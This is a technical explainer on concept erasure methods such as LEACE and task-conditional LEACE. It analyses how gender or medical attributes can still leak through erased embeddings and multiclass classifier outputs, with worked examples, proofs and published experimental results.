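The paper first describes the classifier as fitted on the erased vectors, but then reports refitting it on them as a separate step. The gap of 0.084 therefore presumably comes from a classifier trained on the original vectors and then applied to the erased ones. Refitting raised the gap to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. The higher figure is the relevant one if a company passes on erased vectors and other teams train their own classifiers.

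The accuracy cost was small compared with the seven points that iterative nullspace projection had cost in the RLACE paper's test.

Before the erasure, the classifier recognised women more readily in professions with many women, and the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women was 0.867. LEACE lowered the correlation to 0.392, apparently again without refitting.

Suppose half of all nurses were women and the classifier recognised female nurses as nurses 15.8 percentage points more often than male nurses. Someone who knew that a person was a nurse, and whether the classifier had recognised them as one, could then guess their gender correctly 57.9% of the time.

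### Why a gap is not the same as leakage

In the earlier example, there are equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and women make up 90% of the nurses and 10% of the surgeons. A classifier that always predicts the right profession has a gap of zero, but its label carries 0.53 bits of information about gender.

Now suppose that the classifier must label half of the women and half of the men as nurses, so that the labels reveal nothing about gender. The most accurate way to do this is to label as nurses all the male nurses, five ninths of the female nurses, four ninths of the male surgeons and none of the female surgeons. The classifier then recognises 100% of the male nurses but only 56% of the female ones, a gap of 0.44, even though the leakage is zero.

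So the gap that remained after LEACE does not prove that the classifier recovered gender from the erased vectors. Gender and profession are correlated, so a classifier that assigns each profession to women and men at equal rates will correctly identify the profession of women and men at different rates. Women and men in the same profession may also do different work. If female surgeons wrote more often about treating children, a classifier might mistake more of them for paediatricians without using any other trace of gender.

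A gap shows that the predicted label still depends on gender among people with the same true profession. In the example, every nurse whom the classifier labels a surgeon is a woman. But a reader can use this to infer gender only if they know both the true and predicted professions.

The gap also doesn't depend on which wrong label a person gets. A classifier could correctly label 80% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses, then label the remaining women as dietitians and the remaining men as physicians. The gap for nurses would be zero, but every mistake would reveal the nurse's gender.

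It therefore helps to measure three quantities separately, all in bits. $I(Y; Z)$ is the information that the true profession gives about gender, which doesn't depend on any vector. $I(\hat Y; Z)$ is the information that the predicted profession gives about gender, and it can be larger or smaller than $I(Y; Z)$. The conditional leakage, $I(h(X); Z \mid Y)$, is the information about gender that the erased vector adds once the true profession is known.

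### A class for every word

A language model's output layer computes an affine score for each word or word piece in its vocabulary, so it is a log-linear classifier with tens of thousands of classes (about 30,000 in BERT). Ravfogel and colleagues cite it as an example of a layer that earlier work wrongly considered safe because it is linear.

Theorem 3.4 does not cover what training produces, so it does not show that any existing output layer leaks. But language models are trained to tell words apart, and many words differ in exactly the property a researcher might want to erase.

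Suppose the erased vectors have two coordinates, and the model should predict "is" at (1, 1), "are" at (−1, 1), "was" at (−1, −1) and "were" at (1, −1). The second coordinate gives the tense. The word is singular when the coordinates have the same sign and plural when they differ. These are the four corners of the square again, so LEACE leaves the vectors unchanged and a logistic probe for number learns nothing.

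An output layer with these corners as its weight vectors still predicts the right word every time. The layer needs grammatical number to choose between "is" and "are", but a researcher who erased number in an amnesic probing experiment would see no change in accuracy and might conclude that the layer does not use it.

Published figures suggest that something similar happens in BERT. After Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from the final vectors, the output layer still predicted 61.9% of the words correctly. A word usually determines its part of speech, so someone who saw only the predictions could name the part of speech for most of those words. If the erasure worked, a linear probe could do little better than always naming the most common part of speech. However, much of this leakage follows from predicting the right word. Some words, such as "run", belong to several parts of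 speech, and the erasure method, iterative nullspace projection, may have left some linear information in the vectors.

The language-model experiments in *LEACE* instead measure how much worse a model predicts words after an erasure. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time, accuracy changed little up to layer 8 and fell most at layer 11. They then applied LEACE to the input of every layer in seven larger models. The loss of Meta's LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The models evidently depend on linear information about parts of speech.

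But these experiments did not include a reader to predict the part of speech from the output. The larger models' output layers did not receive erased vectors, because the procedure edits the input to each layer but not the output of the last one. To measure recovery directly, one would erase the concept from the final vector, train one reader on the predicted words and another on the true words, and compare them.

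The result would also depend on whether the software returns logits or log-probabilities, which language models often output. The logits of a guarded vector give a log-linear classifier no information about the concept. But the log-probability of a word is its logit minus the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which is not affine in the vector. In the earlier example of three points on a line, the log-probability of the middle class is −0.79 whenever Z is ⊥ and −1.05 whenever Z is ⊤ (in natural logarithms), so a single threshold recovers the concept.

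### Readers who know the task label

Anyone who knows the tense in the four-word example can read the number off the first coordinate. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, Haijun He and colleagues study people with this kind of knowledge. They consider a hospital that shares vectors computed from medical images so that others can train a classifier for one authorised diagnosis. The recipients may well have the diagnoses too, since training requires them.

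He and colleagues use "imputation" to mean inferring the concept from the true task label alone. No eraser can prevent imputation, because the inference does not use the vector. They argue that an eraser should instead be judged by the conditional leakage, and prove that the usual aim of erasure conflicts with removing this leakage.

The proof rests on an identity for covariances. Let Y be a task label with the values 0 and 1, and count ⊤ as 1 and ⊥ as 0. Write q for the share of people with Y = 1, $\rho_y$ for the share with Z = ⊤ among people with label y, $\mu_y$ for their mean erased vector, and $c_y$ for the covariance between vector and concept among them. Then

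$$\mathrm{Cov}(h(X), Z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

The first two terms on the right measure how the vector varies with the concept within each task class. The last term measures the association that arises because both the vector and the concept vary with the task class. If most nurses are women, and nurses have different vectors from surgeons, then women and men have different average vectors even if gender makes no difference within either profession.

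A global linear certificate makes the left-hand side zero. This leaves

$$(1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 = -\,q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

If the task and the concept are associated ($\rho_1 \ne \rho_0$) and the vectors still carry a linear signal about the task ($\mu_1 \ne \mu_0$), then the right-hand side is nonzero, so at least one of the covariances on the left is nonzero too. A linear probe can therefore predict the concept better than a constant could in at least one task class. Under these conditions, the representation cannot be linearly guarded both globally and within each class.

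The nurses and surgeons from before make this concrete. Suppose that an affine score is 10 for every nurse and 0 for every surgeon. Women then average 9 and men average 1. To equalise the averages, add 8 to every man's score:

| | Surgeons | Nurses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Men, before | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Men, after | 8 | 18 | 9 |

Before the change, someone who knew a person's profession could learn nothing more about their gender from the score. Afterwards, the men in each profession score 8 points more than the women, so equalising the averages has created conditional leakage.

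It has also made the professions harder to tell apart. Female nurses, who now score 10, and male surgeons, who now score 8, make up 90% of the people. With scores this exact, a threshold at 9 still identifies everyone's profession. The predicted label therefore reveals as much about gender as the true profession does, even though women and men have the same average score. With noisier scores, the two large groups overlap.

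He and colleagues calculate this cost for normally distributed scores with the same spread in every group. If nurses and surgeons of the same gender are Δ standard deviations apart, a randomly chosen female nurse outscores a randomly chosen male surgeon with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\,\Delta}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function and β is the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Without the constraint, β drops out of the formula. For Δ = 2, the probability falls from 92% to 61%.

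He and colleagues also prove that the conflict remains with a stronger global eraser. If the vector is completely independent of the concept, and the task and concept are associated, any score that still carries information about the task must depend on the concept within at least one task class.

Conditional leakage can also occur when the task and the concept are unrelated. In an example from He et al., the task label Y and the concept Z are independent fair coin flips, and the erased vector is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. The mutual information between the vector and Z is zero, and Y alone gives no information about Z either. But the vector and Y together determine Z, so the conditional leakage is 1 bit.

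This vector would be useless for predicting Y. Adding Y as a second coordinate fixes that and, after rescaling, produces the four corners of the square.

### Erasing within each task class

Since the two certificates conflict, He and colleagues propose giving up the global one. Their eraser, task-conditional LEACE, makes the mean vectors for the two values of the concept equal within each task class. Like LEACE, it whitens the data, but it removes up to two directions, those of $c_0$ and $c_1$, while LEACE removes one. A hospital needs both task and concept labels to fit the eraser, but can then apply the same affine map to every vector without knowing either label.

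The eraser ensures that, on the data used to fit it, no affine predictor can do better than a constant within either class under any convex loss. The "before" rows in the table of scores already meet this condition, so the eraser would not change them.

The price follows from the covariance identity. With $c_0$ and $c_1$ both zero, it becomes

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h(X), Z) = (\rho_1 - \rho_0)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h(X), Y).$$

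Whenever the task and concept are associated and the vector keeps linear information about the task, the overall group means differ, and an ordinary linear probe can predict the concept again. The eraser is therefore useful when it is acceptable to reveal what the task label implies about gender, and the goal is for the vector to reveal as little as possible beyond that. It can't guarantee that no linear probe will predict gender.

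### Chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested both erasers on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The concept was whether the image showed a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. Of the 3,196 images with a pneumothorax, 1,253 also showed a tube, compared with 170 of the other 16,041.

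RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, turned each image into a vector of 768 numbers. He and colleagues fitted the erasers on one set of patients, trained readers on a second and tested them on a third. The table gives the AUROC for the tube, which is the chance that a reader ranks a random image with a tube above a random one without. For the two rows that involve the vector directly, He and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network and used whichever did better on validation data.

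| What the reader uses | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| True diagnosis only | 0.886 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| Score of a linear diagnosis classifier | 0.909 | 0.569 | 0.835 |
| Vector only | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Vector, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, a reader could still learn a good deal from the vector about which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube. A hospital running the usual checks would miss this, because a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, and a reader with only the vector did worse than someone who knew only the diagnosis.

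Most of this conditional leakage was nonlinear, since the logistic reader reached only 0.606. Even that figure combines the effect the identity predicts with the error from applying an eraser to new patients. He and colleagues later separated the two by fitting the erasers on the vectors they released. After LEACE, the logistic reader still scored 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. After task-conditional LEACE, it scored 0.502 and 0.483, no better than chance.

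After LEACE, the linear classifier's score revealed little about the tube, but the classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax also fell from 0.907 to 0.731. A small neural network trained for the same diagnosis lost only 0.021, and its score still predicted the presence of a tube with an AUROC of 0.880. LEACE had kept linear classifiers from using the link between diagnosis and treatment, but had not removed it.

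Task-conditional LEACE brought the linear classifier back to 0.865 and left the conditional leakage almost unchanged. Because it loses the global certificate, both figures in the two middle rows are higher than after LEACE. An auditor who tested only readers without the diagnosis would conclude that it leaks more than LEACE.

A third method, orthogonalization, shows how misleading equal means can be. It regresses the vectors on the tube label and subtracts the fitted part, which shifts the vector of every image with a tube by the average difference between the groups. This is the same operation as adding 8 to every man's score. Orthogonalization raised the neural network's AUROC within diagnoses from 0.877 to 0.944, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with vectors from BiomedCLIP, a biomedical image and text model.

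The study covers one pair of labels, and each test set contained only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. Using shuffled labels, He and colleagues estimated that noise alone could produce a figure of up to 0.578, far below the 0.771 measured after LEACE.

### Faces

To test whether the pattern holds more widely, He and colleagues used CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities labeled for 40 attributes. They chose 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept, and used vectors from four image models. In the most strongly associated pair, the task was to detect a smile and the concept was high cheekbones.

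After LEACE, readers given the task label reached an average AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the image model. They kept at least 91.5% of the advantage over chance they had on the original vectors. As with the X-rays, most of the remaining advantage came from nonlinear readers. On vectors from CLIP, one of the four models, a logistic reader had an average AUROC of 0.579 overall and 0.619 on the third of the pairs with the strongest associations.

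LEACE makes it harder for a linear task classifier to rank two images that differ in both task label and concept, like the female nurses and male surgeons in the example. Task-conditional LEACE avoided about two thirds of this loss in the strongly associated third of the pairs and made little difference in the rest. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not significant in the planned test after He and colleagues corrected for testing several hypotheses.

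### Surgeons and nurses

In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Mathieu Pont and Christoph Garth measured conditional leakage on the biographies themselves. They used only the biographies of surgeons and nurses and reduced each BERT vector to 128 numbers. They trained a separate linear probe for gender on each profession, then gave each test biography to the probe for its true profession. Their score is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, as a percentage, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

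The two probes scored 98.6 on the original vectors and 95.1 after LEACE, although a single linear probe for everyone scored less than 10. LEACE barely reduced what linear probes could recover when the profession was known.

In Pont and Garth's counts for the 8,136 test biographies, 90% of the women are nurses and 87% of the men are surgeons, so guessing gender from the true profession alone scores 76. The score after LEACE is well above this, at 95.1, so the vector must add information. The two probes' score of 77.6 after iterative nullspace projection is much harder to interpret. The probes gave women and men equal weight within each profession, which discourages them from simply guessing the more common gender, but a reader could score almost as high using the true profession without the vector.

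Pont and Garth did not train a reader to guess gender from the predicted professions, but their accuracy figures give a lower limit on how well one could do. With these counts, a classifier whose label was independent of gender could be correct for at most 69% of the people. After LEACE, their linear profession classifier was correct for 76.6% of them, and for at least 59.5% of the people in each combination of gender and profession. Both figures can hold only if women were labeled "nurse" at least 26 percentage points more often than men, so guessing "woman" for that label scores at least 26.

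| What the reader uses | Score for gender |
|---|---|
| True profession | 76 |
| Predicted profession after LEACE | at least 26 |
| Erased vector, one linear probe for everybody | under 10 |
| Erased vector, one linear probe per profession | 95 |

The profession classifier is a linear threshold on the erased vectors, yet it separates women from men better than the logistic probe trained to do so. The threshold at 9 in the table of scores did the same, because two groups with equal means can still fall above a threshold at different rates.

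Before applying LEACE, Pont and Garth's own method passes the vectors through a small neural network trained to separate profession from gender. This raises profession accuracy to 94.7%, and a single linear probe for gender still scores under 10. But by the same counting argument, a classifier this accurate must label women "nurse" at least 63 percentage points more often than men.

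## Which adversaries a linear certificate covers

Ravfogel and colleagues advise eraser designers to consider the specific adversary they want to stop. A reader applied to the downstream classifier's output forms, together with that classifier, a single predictor on h(X). A linear certificate covers the reader if the certificate's family contains this combined predictor. Otherwise, the reader may succeed even when the certificate is perfect.

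### The composition rule

The earlier argument about processing and V-information works for any loss ℓ and any family R of readers. As before, V is the certificate's family and t turns h(X) into the classifier's output. If applying t and then r gives a predictor in V for every reader r in R, then

$$\inf_{r \in R} \mathbb E\big[\ell(r(t(h(X))), Z)\big] \;\ge\; \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[\ell(f(h(X)), Z)\big],$$

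so if no predictor in V beats the best constant by ε or more, no reader in R does either. The loss ℓ is the same on both sides, so the rule can't turn a certificate in log loss into one in accuracy.

A certificate for a large family of predictors also covers any smaller family within it, as long as both contain every constant predictor. Xu and colleagues prove that adding predictors to a family cannot raise its V-entropies. A representation guarded against neural networks is therefore also guarded against the log-linear models among them, but the converse does not hold.

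For a perfect certificate in log loss, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, if the guarantee is to hold on every dataset with equal means. Suppose that a log-linear reader's score, seen as a function g of the erased vector, is not affine. Then there are points u and v and a weight λ between 0 and 1 for which

$$g(\lambda u + (1-\lambda) v) \ne \lambda\, g(u) + (1-\lambda)\, g(v).$$

A dataset can place everyone with Z = ⊥ at the point λu + (1 − λ)v and split the people with Z = ⊤ between u and v in the proportions λ and 1 − λ. Both groups then have the same mean, so the certificate is perfect, but the average of g differs between them. A reader can therefore lower its log loss by giving g a small weight. The three points on a line were the simplest dataset of this kind.

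A log-linear reader can put all its weight on one entry of the output, so the rule reduces to checking that every entry is an affine function of h(X). Logits pass, even when divided by a fixed temperature, and so does principal component analysis once its directions are fixed. Rounding the scores or replacing them with their ranks fails.

The certificate also doesn't cover scaling each vector to length 1, which people often do before comparing vectors. In the skewed data, X is 1 or −9 in one group and −1 or 9 in the other. Scaling to length 1 leaves only the sign of X, which raises the log-linear V-information from 0 to 0.53 bits. The normalisation layers inside language models also rescale each vector by an amount that depends on the vector. The language-model experiments in *LEACE* apply the eraser immediately after each of these layers, so the certificate still holds for the linear maps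 that come next. It would not hold for those maps if the eraser came before the normalisation.

The rule depends on which readers are in R, and nobody can enforce that choice. Anyone who has the logits can compute the label from them. On the four corners of the square, doing so raises the information a logistic reader can extract from 0 bits to 1. A company that releases logits instead of labels therefore releases at least as much information, and is protected only against people who feed the logits directly into a linear model.

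### Five outputs and two certificates

The table applies the rule to a log-linear reader. The log-loss certificate is perfect, so the group means are equal. Under the accuracy certificate, no affine threshold beats a constant guess by ε or more, where ε > 0 and the concept is balanced.

| What the reader receives | Log-loss certificate | Accuracy certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The vector h(X) (a direct affine probe) | Covered | Covered |
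| Logits, any number of classes | Covered | Covered |
| Two-class label | Not covered | Covered |
| Label from three or more classes | Not covered | Not covered |
| Softmax probabilities, three or more classes | Not covered | Not covered |

If the certificate doesn't cover an adversary, some datasets that pass it can still leak to that adversary. Others leak nothing, such as those where the two groups have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix.

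In the left column, a two-class label can leak almost all the information about the group. In a general version of the skewed data, X is 1 for most of the ⊤ group and $-(1-a)/a$ for the remaining share a, with the signs reversed for the ⊥ group. Both means are still zero, but the sign of X carries 1 − H(a, 1 − a) bits about the group, which is 0.99 bits when a = 0.001.

The entries in the right column concern hard guesses, but the accuracy certificate also limits log loss. Let s be a probe's affine score in favour of ⊤. Compared with a constant guess of ½, a person with Z = ⊤ saves the probe $1 - \log_2(1+e^{-s})$ bits. Define

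$$G(s) = \max\big(1 - \log_2(1 + e^{-s}),\, -1\big).$$

The saving for a person with Z = ⊤ is at most G(s), and a little algebra shows that the saving for a person with Z = ⊥ is at most −G(s). The average saving is therefore at most

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb E[G(s) \mid \top] - \mathbb E[G(s) \mid \bot]\big).$$

G rises from −1 to 1 as s grows, so one can build it from many small steps, each a threshold on s. The certificate keeps the difference between the two groups below 2ε at every threshold. The heights of the steps sum to 2, so the average saving is at most ½ × 2 × 2ε = 2ε bits.

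So on balanced data, a representation guarded to within 1 percentage point of accuracy is also guarded to within 0.02 bits against every log-linear probe. The converse fails by a wide margin on the skewed data. The argument works for any score that always rises or always falls as s increases, so it also covers a log-linear probe that reads a two-class classifier's probability. The log-loss certificate does not cover that probe.

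### The loss matters as much as the family

Both certificates concern the same affine scores and differ only in the loss. For a concept with separate values, such as gender, the equal-means theorem covers all convex losses. *LEACE* extends its eraser to concepts measured on a scale, such as age, but restricts the guarantee there to squared error, the loss of ordinary least-squares regression.

A small example shows that the restriction is needed. Suppose that X and Z are both 1 for 45% of people and both −1 for another 45%. For 5% of people X is 3 and Z is −3, and for the remaining 5% X is −3 and Z is 3. The covariance is

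$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 9 = 0,$$

so no linear regression can reduce the squared error. But the rule "predict Z = X" is exactly right for 90% of people and wrong by 6 for the rest. Its average absolute error is 0.6, half the 1.2 of the best constant. Absolute error is convex too, and the same family of predictors goes from useless to useful when it replaces squared error.

For a balanced binary concept, changing the loss from log loss to accuracy changes a perfect certificate from a condition on averages into a condition on the whole distribution. In log loss, perfection means that the two groups have equal means. For vectors with 256 entries, that is 256 equations. In accuracy, take any direction θ and any cut-off c, and consider the rule "guess ⊤ if $\theta^\top h(X) > c$". Its accuracy is

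$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(P(\theta^\top h(X) > c \mid \top) - P(\theta^\top h(X) > c \mid \bot)\big).$$

If no threshold beats ½, the difference in brackets can't be positive. It can't be negative either, because the opposite rule would then beat ½. So every half-space has the same probability in both groups, whatever its direction and cut-off.

Now fix θ and vary c. The score $\theta^\top h(X)$ has the same cumulative distribution in both groups, and hence

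$$\mathbb E\big[e^{i\theta^\top h(X)} \mid \top\big] = \mathbb E\big[e^{i\theta^\top h(X)} \mid \bot\big].$$

This equality holds for every θ. As a function of θ, each side is the characteristic function of the whole vector within one group. A characteristic function determines a distribution, so the two groups have identical distributions. This is the Cramér–Wold theorem, which Harald Cramér and Herman Wold published in 1936. It states that the distributions of all one-dimensional projections of a random vector determine the distribution of the vector itself.

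Identical distributions mean that h(X) is independent of Z, so their mutual information is zero. By the data-processing inequality, the labels and probabilities of any classifier applied to h(X) then contain no information about Z, regardless of the number of classes. A perfect certificate against linear thresholds therefore covers every classifier applied to h(X). Like Proposition 4.4, this result requires a balanced concept or balanced accuracy.

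No ordinary dataset meets this standard exactly, so in practice ε is always above zero. Suppose that N people, half of them ⊤, all have different erased vectors. There is a direction in which no two of them tie, and a threshold can separate the person furthest along it from everyone else. A rule that predicts that person's own value of Z for them and the other value for everyone else is correct for N/2 + 1 people, so its accuracy is ½ + 1/N. An eraser could prevent this only by mapping women and men onto exactly the same vectors.

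### What a small tolerance lets through

A nearly perfect accuracy certificate gives nearly perfect protection when there are two classes, by Proposition 4.4, but not in general. The constructions below are not from the paper.

On the line of 51 points, a classifier with 51 classes recovers the concept, although no threshold is right more than 51% of the time. This example belongs to a family with one member for every odd number M. Each member has M points on a line, with Z alternating between ⊤ and ⊥ and starting and ending with ⊤. Each interior point has a share 1/(M − 1) of the people, and each end point has half that. Both values of Z are equally common, and both groups have their mean in the middle of the line.

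Move a threshold along the line from the left and keep a running total of the ⊤ share minus the ⊥ share. After the first point the total is 1/(2(M − 1)). The next point subtracts twice that amount, the one after adds it back, and so on to the end. The total never moves further from zero than it did at the start, so the best threshold has accuracy

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{2(M-1)}.$$

A classifier with a class for each point recovers Z exactly. However small the tolerance, some M passes the certificate and still leaks the full bit.

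On this line the leakage at least grows slowly with the number of classes. A K-class log-linear classifier divides a line into at most K intervals, with K − 1 cuts between them. If the running total stays within ε of zero at every cut, the ⊤ and ⊥ shares in the intervals differ by less than 2(K − 1)ε in all. A reader who guesses the more common value in each interval is right with probability below

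$$\frac12 + (K-1)\,\varepsilon.$$

If h(X) were a single number guarded with ε = 0.001, nobody could guess gender with more than 52.7% accuracy, even from a label with 28 possible professions.

With two coordinates, this slow growth disappears. Suppose the people are divided equally among n circles centered on the origin, with radii 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and spread evenly around each circle. As on the square, Z is ⊤ where the two coordinates have the same sign. A classifier with one class per quadrant and the same four weight vectors as before recovers Z exactly, because the highest-scoring class depends only on a point's direction from the origin.

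Linear thresholds do poorly on the circles. A line that misses a circle leaves all of it on one side, where half of the people are ⊤. A line that passes near the centre of a circle cuts it almost in half, and every half-circle contains equal lengths of ⊤ and ⊥. A line at distance c from the origin therefore gains accuracy mainly on circles with a radius close to c. The gain on any one circle is at most ¼, which the line reaches by cutting off exactly one quadrant of a circle with radius $\sqrt2\,c$. On a larger circle of radius r it is at most

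$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{c}{r},$$

which roughly halves each time the radius doubles. Added up over all the circles, the gains come to less than ½ for any line. Averaged over n circles, they come to less than 1/(2n).

No threshold is right more than 55% of the time with ten circles, or more than 51% with 50. In both cases, a four-class label reveals the whole concept. The largest of 50 circles would have a radius of more than 10¹⁴, and real erased vectors don't vary that much in length. But the example rules out any general theorem that limits what a four-class label can reveal given a small positive ε.

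Three classes are a special case, because a partial guarantee survives. A reader of a three-class label either makes the same guess for everybody or singles out one cell. That cell is where its class beats both of the others, so it is the intersection of two half-spaces. Let a and b be +1 where the class wins each comparison and −1 where it loses. Let z be +1 for people who have the value that the reader guesses inside the cell, and −1 for the rest. The reader's guess is the sign of a + b − 1, which is 1 inside the cell and −1 or −3 outside it. So z(a + b − 1) is at least 1 for every correct guess and at least −3 for every wrong one. If the reader is wrong about a share e of the people, then

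$$1 - 4e \;\le\; \mathbb E[z(a+b-1)] \;<\; 4\varepsilon.$$

The right-hand inequality holds because the certificate keeps the averages of za and zb each below 2ε, and the average of z is zero for a balanced concept. The reader's accuracy is therefore below ¾ + ε. This limit can't be much lower. On the circles, a three-class classifier can have one cell equal to the quadrant where both coordinates are positive, and a reader who guesses ⊤ in that cell and ⊥ elsewhere is right 75% of the time.

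| Classes | Limit on the reader's accuracy, one coordinate | Limit, two or more coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ½ + ε | ½ + ε |
| 3 | ½ + 2ε | ¾ + ε |
| 4 | ½ + 3ε | 1 |

### As the number of classes grows

In these examples the vector determines the concept, so up to one full bit could leak. When the groups overlap, at most the mutual information I(h(X); Z) can leak, and with enough classes the leakage through a label can come arbitrarily close to this limit.

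To see why, cover a large region of the space with a grid of equal cubes, and make the centre of each cube the centre of a class. A classifier that assigns each vector to its nearest centre is log-linear, and inside the region its cells are the cubes. Now halve the side of the cubes again and again, while enlarging the region so that the share of people outside it shrinks to nothing. Within each cube, the share of people with Z = ⊤ approaches the probability of ⊤ given the exact vector, by a standard convergence theorem for nested partitions. The entropy of Z given the label then falls towards the entropy of Z given the vector, so that

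$$\sup_{\text{all classifiers, all } K} I(\hat Y; Z) = I(h(X); Z).$$

The data-processing inequality keeps the left side from exceeding the right. A log-linear reader of the label gets all of this information too.

Few classes may be enough to come close. Let X be a single number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let Z be ⊤ with probability |2X − 1|. People near the ends are then mostly ⊤ and people near the middle mostly ⊥. Both groups have a mean of ½, so the log-linear V-information is zero, while the mutual information is

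$$1 - \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.279 \text{ bits}.$$

For two classes the table uses the best single cut, and for three or more it cuts the line at equally spaced values of |2X − 1|:

| Classes | Information about Z in the label |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 bits |
| 3 | 0.19 bits |
| 5 | 0.23 bits |
| 7 | 0.25 bits |
| 19 | 0.27 bits |

A grid attack is impractical in many dimensions. Splitting each coordinate in two already gives about 10⁷⁷ classes for a vector with 256 entries. But the limit implies that a proof that no log-linear classifier, with any number of classes, can leak more than B bits is also a proof that the mutual information is at most B. That bound in turn covers every classifier. So no condition weaker than low mutual information would make the labels of all multiclass classifiers safe, and erasers meant to provide such a guarantee have to be designed for independence.

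### New people

Even where the composition rule holds, the certificate covers only the data used to fit LEACE. LEACE makes the group means equal for the people in that data, so a logistic probe trained on them must fail. For other people, the means are only approximately equal.

He and colleagues estimate the difference in an appendix to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They work in whitened coordinates, where each group has a spread of about 1 in every direction. Let δ be the true difference between the group means and $\hat\delta = \delta + \xi$ the difference in the fitting data. The error ξ has a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)) in each of its d coordinates, where n is the number of people and p is the share with Z = ⊤. The eraser removes the direction of $\hat\delta$, not of δ. What remains of the true difference is the part of ξ at right angles to $\hat\delta$, and its squared length is about

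$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

As long as the concept was clearly visible in the original vectors, its strength (the size of δ) makes no difference.

For normally distributed groups, a reader who knew the exact direction of this remainder would reach an AUROC of

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2\,n\,p(1-p)}}\right).$$

He and colleagues treat this as a rough upper reference, because a real attacker has to estimate the direction from their own data. For the celebrity photographs, the fitting sets had about 93,000 images and the vectors had 768 entries, so the formula gives 0.55 for an attribute that half of the images have. The linear readers that He and colleagues trained scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new faces, averaged over the attribute pairs. Neural readers scored at least 0.863 on the same faces, so sampling error explains only a small part of what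 LEACE left behind.

It can matter much more when one group is small. Since 1/(np(1 − p)) equals one over the size of the first group plus one over the size of the second, the smaller group contributes most of the sum. The X-ray fitting sets had about 11,000 images, but only 7% of them showed a chest tube, and the formula gives 0.76. Task-conditional LEACE estimates a separate direction for patients without a pneumothorax, and only about 100 of these patients in each fitting set had a tube. Among them, a logistic reader did no better than chance when He and colleagues fitted the eraser on the released vectors, but it scored 0.651 when they fitted it on other patients, as a hospital would. After ordinary LEACE it scored 0.608.

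The estimate also gives a realistic value for ε. If two normally distributed groups have means a small distance m apart, a log-linear probe gains about $p(1-p)\,m^2/(2\ln 2)$ bits. Putting in the squared length above cancels the factor p(1 − p) and leaves

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{d-1}{2n\ln 2} \approx 0.72\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

For the 255,710 training biographies and vectors with 256 entries, this is about 0.0007 bits. That estimate relies on idealised assumptions, and the provable guarantee is much weaker. Xu and colleagues give a bound on the gap between empirical and true V-information. If no predicted probability can fall below 5%, their bound for these biographies is about 0.04 bits at 90% confidence, even before adding the term for the complexity of the family.

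A log-loss certificate always looks perfect on the data used to fit LEACE, even though it isn't perfect for the population. Sampling error has the opposite effect on an accuracy certificate, which never looks perfect on a finite sample of distinct vectors, even if vector and concept are independent. With enough directions to choose from, some threshold will fit the noise. Its gain over chance is of the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$, or about 0.03 for the biographies, so even an auditor who could find the best threshold on the training data couldn't tell a gain of 1 percentage point from chance.

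Fitting an eraser on more data doesn't help if someone later changes the population. An eraser fitted on all 28 professions makes the average vectors of women and men equal across the whole dataset. If a team keeps only the nurses and surgeons, the averages can differ again, and a linear probe may predict gender even though the certificate was perfect for the full dataset. A company that shares one set of erased vectors with many teams can't know which people each team will keep.

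## Guarantees that extend to multiclass classifiers, and their cost

To keep every multiclass classifier from revealing a concept, an eraser has to leave little mutual information between the erased vector and the concept. Researchers can prove that little remains when the eraser outputs only a small number of distinct vectors. For erasers that output ordinary vectors, they can match the distributions of the two concept groups and test the result, but the tests don't prove that little information remains. The remaining option is to choose the downstream classifier in advance and measure how much its predicted labels reveal about the concept.

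### A bound that covers every classifier

A proof that $I(h(X); Z) \le B$ limits every later label to B bits about Z. For a balanced concept, Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy, because any reader that is right with probability a must satisfy

$$1 - H(a, 1-a) \le B.$$

With B = 0.01 bits, no predictor is correct more than 55.9% of the time, and with B = 0.001 bits the limit is 51.9%. For a given B, the limit does not depend on the number of classes.

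Proving an upper bound on the mutual information is the hard part. A trained probe gives only a lower bound, because a better probe might find more information. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) identifies this problem in much of the work on fair representations. Several methods, including that of Gupta and colleagues (2021), bound the unfairness of later classifiers by a quantity that nobody can compute in practice. These methods have to use an approximation in training, and the bound does not hold for the approximation.

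Jovanović and colleagues therefore require a practical certificate to hold with high probability for a finite dataset, without assuming anything about the distribution of the data or the type of classifier. Its designers must also show on real data that its bound is below 1, since a difference between two rates can never exceed 1. A linear certificate doesn't meet the requirement about classifiers because it covers only linear ones.

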